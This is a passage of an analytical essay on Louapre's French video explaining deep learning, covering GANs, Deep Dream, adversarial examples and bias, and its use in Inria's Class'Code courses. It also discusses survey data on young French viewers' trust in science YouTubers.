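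Radford and colleagues trained their generator on a little over three million bedroom photos. They removed about 275,000 near-duplicates to reduce the risk that it would memorise the photos. When they gradually changed the generator's 100 input numbers, the rooms it produced changed smoothly and remained plausible, and in one series a large window slowly appeared. A generator that only stored photos would be more likely to jump from one to the next. When they switched off 200 of the generator's internal feature maps associated with windows, it mostly replaced the windows with other objects.

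Louapre says that the new picture will have the features we put in, but nobody assigned meanings to this generator's 100 numbers in advance, so a user cannot simply ask for a window. His description fits the chairs better if they came from the system in LeCun's slides, because that system learned from labelled examples.

Deep Dream, the source of Google's psychedelic pictures, uses a single network that has already learned to recognise things. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) chose a layer and repeatedly altered a picture to strengthen whatever the layer detected in it. This is like training in reverse, since the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and two pixels both have the value 1, its response is 2 − 1 = 1. If each step changes the pixels by a tenth of the response times the weights, they become 1.2 and 0.9, and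 the response rises to 1.5. The next step changes the pixels more because the response is now stronger, and the response rises to 2.25.

The method exaggerates what the network already weakly detects, so a cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes more and more like one. Louapre borrows this cloud comparison from Google, but wrongly says that the network was forced to see something else. Animals were common in the results because Google's network had trained mostly on pictures of animals.

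### The forecast and the missing risks

The applications in the video include sorting the 800 million pictures that Louapre says people upload to Facebook every day, describing images for partially sighted people, and helping a self-driving car tell a crumpled paper bag from a rock. He ends by saying he is sure that such algorithms will be everywhere in a few years. In the video's description, he promises a revolution in artificial intelligence "et bientôt notre quotidien" (and soon our daily lives). LeCun was equally confident. One of his slides reads "ConvNets are Everywhere (or soon will be)", and he noted that Tesla's latest cars already used them for driver assistance.

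The forecast was right. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and its chatbot runs on deep networks. Louapre did not foresee how much of this use would involve conversation, since nearly all his examples are pictures.

Louapre cautions that image recognition sometimes fails, that artificial networks are far from the human brain and that Deep Dream is only an anecdote. He also jokes about algorithms analysing the private lives we share on social networks. But he treats failures as occasional, although by 2016 researchers knew of more systematic ones.

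In Google's post on Deep Dream, Mordvintsev and colleagues generated pictures of what a network took for a dumbbell. The dumbbells came with arms attached, perhaps because the network had never trained on a picture of one without a weightlifter. The same weakness can harm people. In 2015, Google apologised after its Photos app labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas.

The other was deliberate deception. Szegedy and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify a picture it had recognised correctly. This is possible partly because a picture has so many pixels. Louapre's small photo has 160,000. If a single sigmoid neuron were connected to all of them, with weights averaging 0.01 in size and pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker could raise every pixel that has a positive weight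 by 0.01 and lower every other pixel by the same amount. Each change would be invisible, but together they would raise the weighted sum by 160,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 16, enough to move the output from 0.0003 to 0.9997. For a full network, the attacker can calculate the direction of each change by backpropagation to the pixels, as in Deep Dream. A self-driving car that has to tell a paper bag from a rock could be vulnerable to the same trick.

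## How French audiences received and used the video

The best-documented use of Louapre's video was in a master's programme for international students, rather than in a French school. Class'Code's *Informatics and Digital Creation online free open course* introduces those students to basic computer science and includes the video in its first semester. Inria, the French national research institute for digital science, leads Class'Code, a training programme in computational thinking. The course is on the website Pixees, which republished the video. According to *Des ressources pour les activités de médiation* (2021), professional science communicators and Inria researchers make the site's teaching resources together.

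### A master's course in educational technology

Students in SmartEdTech, a master's programme at Université Côte d'Azur, watch the video at the end of a unit on robotics and AI, after one item on what AI is and two on robots, and then take a quiz. *When a Master of Sciences on EdTech becomes an International Community* (Romero, Lefèvre and Viéville, 2020) reports that 90% of the programme is online and that about 40 people from 25 countries joined in its first 18 months, including teachers, university professors and app developers.

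Romero and colleagues don't mention the video, and its place in the course doesn't show how many students watched it. Even if all of them did, they were a small group of professionals, most from outside France.

The course was online by June 2019, when *Peut-on former les enseignant·e·s en un rien de temps?* (Mariais, Roche and colleagues, 2019) linked to it. The English transcript, or at least the current copy, seems to be later, because its web address contains the date June 2022.

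Besides the transcript, the Pixees page for Louapre's video has a glossary of six terms. Its entry on machine learning gives students "parameters," the technical word for Louapre's knobs. The entry on graphics processors is less useful because it mentions only calculations for displaying graphics. These chips help with deep learning by doing many multiplications at once, whether or not the input is a picture.

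Nobody seems to have proofread the transcript closely. Pixees (2022) titled it "What is peep learning" and left in the wrong number of brain connections. Students who couldn't follow the French could rely only on this transcript.

### Possible use in French schools

Class'Code's course for the master's students grew out of a French MOOC, a free online course open to anyone. The MOOC prepared teachers for ICN, an optional lycée subject combining computing with digital projects. Riot (2017), writing on a French education site, said the MOOC was mainly for lycée ICN teachers and required no background in computing.

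By 2019 more than 20,000 people had enrolled in the MOOC, and about half had used at least some of the material. Mariais and colleagues estimate that it reached 20 to 25% of ICN teachers. They don't mention Louapre's video, and the MOOC may not have had the same contents as the master's course. If the MOOC did include the video, far more French teachers came across it there than students did in the master's programme.

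The page for the master's students also directs fluent French speakers to the "S" and "N" sections of a French course. These letters match the parts of another MOOC, for SNT, the digital-science subject that became compulsory in the first year of lycée in September 2019. More than 8,000 people enrolled within days after the MOOC opened in March 2019, and 87% of those who answered the first questionnaire were teachers. The "N" materials covered digital culture and may have included the video, but this is a guess based on the labels.

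Pearltrees links the video to users' collections called "SNT", "Intelligence artificielle" and "intéressant" (interesting). Either a teacher or a pupil could have made the "SNT" collection, and saving a link doesn't show that anyone played the video in class. The SNT syllabus has seven themes: data, the internet, location, the web, digital photography, connected objects and social networks. AI is not a theme of its own, so a teacher would probably have used a video on deep learning as an extra.

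Pixees (2020) included Louapre's video, listed at 20 minutes and 6 seconds, among 22 videos and podcasts in a French list of further resources on AI. It appears directly after LeCun's inaugural lecture. The list also includes an 11-minute video explaining deep learning and neural networks.

The list probably accompanied an introductory AI course that Class'Code opened for registration in February 2020, since every part of that course came with further resources. The course was for anyone "de 7 à 107 ans" (aged 7 to 107), not specifically for schools. People working with Inria were still recommending the video four years after its release, although the field had changed quickly.

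The video's inclusion on a reading list is the closest thing to a specialist verdict on it, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because someone can recommend a video without checking its claims. No published criticism by a specialist has turned up, nor has a lesson plan or worksheet based on the video.

### Views and subscribers

No dated view count or collection of viewers' comments has turned up. BetaSeries, a site for tracking television series, reproduces Louapre's description of the episode but gives no audience figures. Even a view count would not show how many different people watched, how many stayed for all 20 minutes or how many were in France.

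Figures for the channel are easier to find. Louapre's publisher, Albin Michel, credits Science Étonnante with 1.5 million subscribers and mentions the Jean Perrin prize, a French award for popularising science. The subscriber count and the prize both concern his work as a whole, and the count dates from years after 2016. Many subscribers may have come for a later video on physics and never watched the one on deep learning, and people can watch a video without subscribing.

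### The young audience for science videos

*Les 15-25 ans et les YouTubers scientifiques* (de Leusse-Le Guillou, Perronnet and colleagues, 2020) presents the most detailed figures on young French viewers. They come from a survey by the polling company Ipsos for Lecture Jeunesse, an association that promotes reading and writing among young people. Ipsos questioned 1,000 people aged 15 to 25 online between 27 September and 4 October 2019, using quotas to match the national population on characteristics such as sex, age and region. The youngest were about 11 when Louapre's video came out.

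The Ipsos survey has no figure for Science Étonnante because Louapre was not among the 12 science YouTubers it asked about by name. Among respondents who watched science videos, 74% knew at least one of the 12.

The size of the audience depends heavily on how Ipsos worded the question. When YouTube users chose from a list of general subjects, 30% said they usually watched videos about science. When Ipsos offered 11 narrower topics, 76% of the whole sample said they watched at least one of them. The most popular were high-tech and the human body and health, at 39% each, so the 76% may include people who watched only phone reviews. Computing and coding, the topic closest to Louapre's video, reached 24%.

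About 43% of the sample watched a science video at least once a week. The later questions went only to the 761 people who watched science videos at all. Of these, 55% usually chose videos shorter than ten minutes, while 37% usually watched videos of ten to 30 minutes, like Louapre's. His video was therefore longer than most of them usually chose, although 71% said they watched science videos in one go.

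Some 46% of viewers had found science channels through recommendations on YouTube's home page and 45% through a search, compared with 21% through a teacher. Among secondary-school pupils, 27% had found them through a teacher. French teachers therefore send pupils to science videos, which makes it more plausible that some used Louapre's.

### Trust and learning

In the Ipsos survey, 87% of viewers agreed that science YouTubers make scientific information easy to understand, and 80% agreed that they cite sources that can be checked. Checkable sources were very important to 59% of viewers, but only 16% said the same of a scientific degree, training or job. The four research papers in Louapre's description should therefore do more for his credibility with viewers than his doctorate. Yet only 23% said they often searched the internet to check a science video, and 15% said they often went on to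 read a book or article on the subject.

Ipsos also asked how reliable science YouTubers were compared with other sources:

| Compared with | Less reliable | Equally reliable | More reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A radio programme or podcast | 15% | 59% | 26% |
| A television report | 18% | 61% | 21% |
| A science lesson in class | 30% | 57% | 14% |
| A science book or magazine | 35% | 53% | 12% |
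| An exhibition or museum | 38% | 48% | 13% |
| A university lecture | 43% | 45% | 12% |

On balance, viewers trusted YouTubers less than academic sources, as De Leusse-Le Guillou and colleagues emphasise, but "equally reliable" was the most common answer in every comparison, even with a university lecture. Many young viewers could therefore be as likely to believe a mistake in a science video as one made in class.

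Lecture Jeunesse's companion study used interviews with 25 volunteers aged 15 to 18. People who find science videos boring have little reason to volunteer, so keen viewers are likely to be over-represented. The interviews can show why enthusiasts watch and how they decide whom to believe, but not how common their habits are among teenagers.

Viewers can trust a video without learning from it. When Ipsos asked viewers why they watched science videos instead of reading, 17% said they remembered more that way, but Ipsos did not test whether they did. For 11% of viewers, and 18% of secondary pupils, the main reason for watching was to improve school results or understand a lesson, but this does not show whether the videos helped them do so.

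When Mariais and colleagues assessed their own MOOC for ICN teachers, more than 90% of those who answered the final questionnaire rated their satisfaction at 4 or 5 out of 5. But only 340 people answered it, compared with 3,094 for the opening one, and those who had done well were probably more likely to reply. Mariais and colleagues write that enthusiastic comments "ne prouvent en rien" (in no way prove) that the course works, so they rely more on quizzes and submitted work.

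The quiz in the master's course could provide some evidence of this kind about Louapre's video, but no results seem to be public. The quiz also covers the whole unit on robotics and AI, so students might score well without having learned much from the video. A better test would ask viewers the same questions before and after watching, such as which numbers change during training and what happens to them afterwards. The available evidence shows that the video was recommended and included in one course, but it doesn't measure reach, trust, use in French classrooms or learning.
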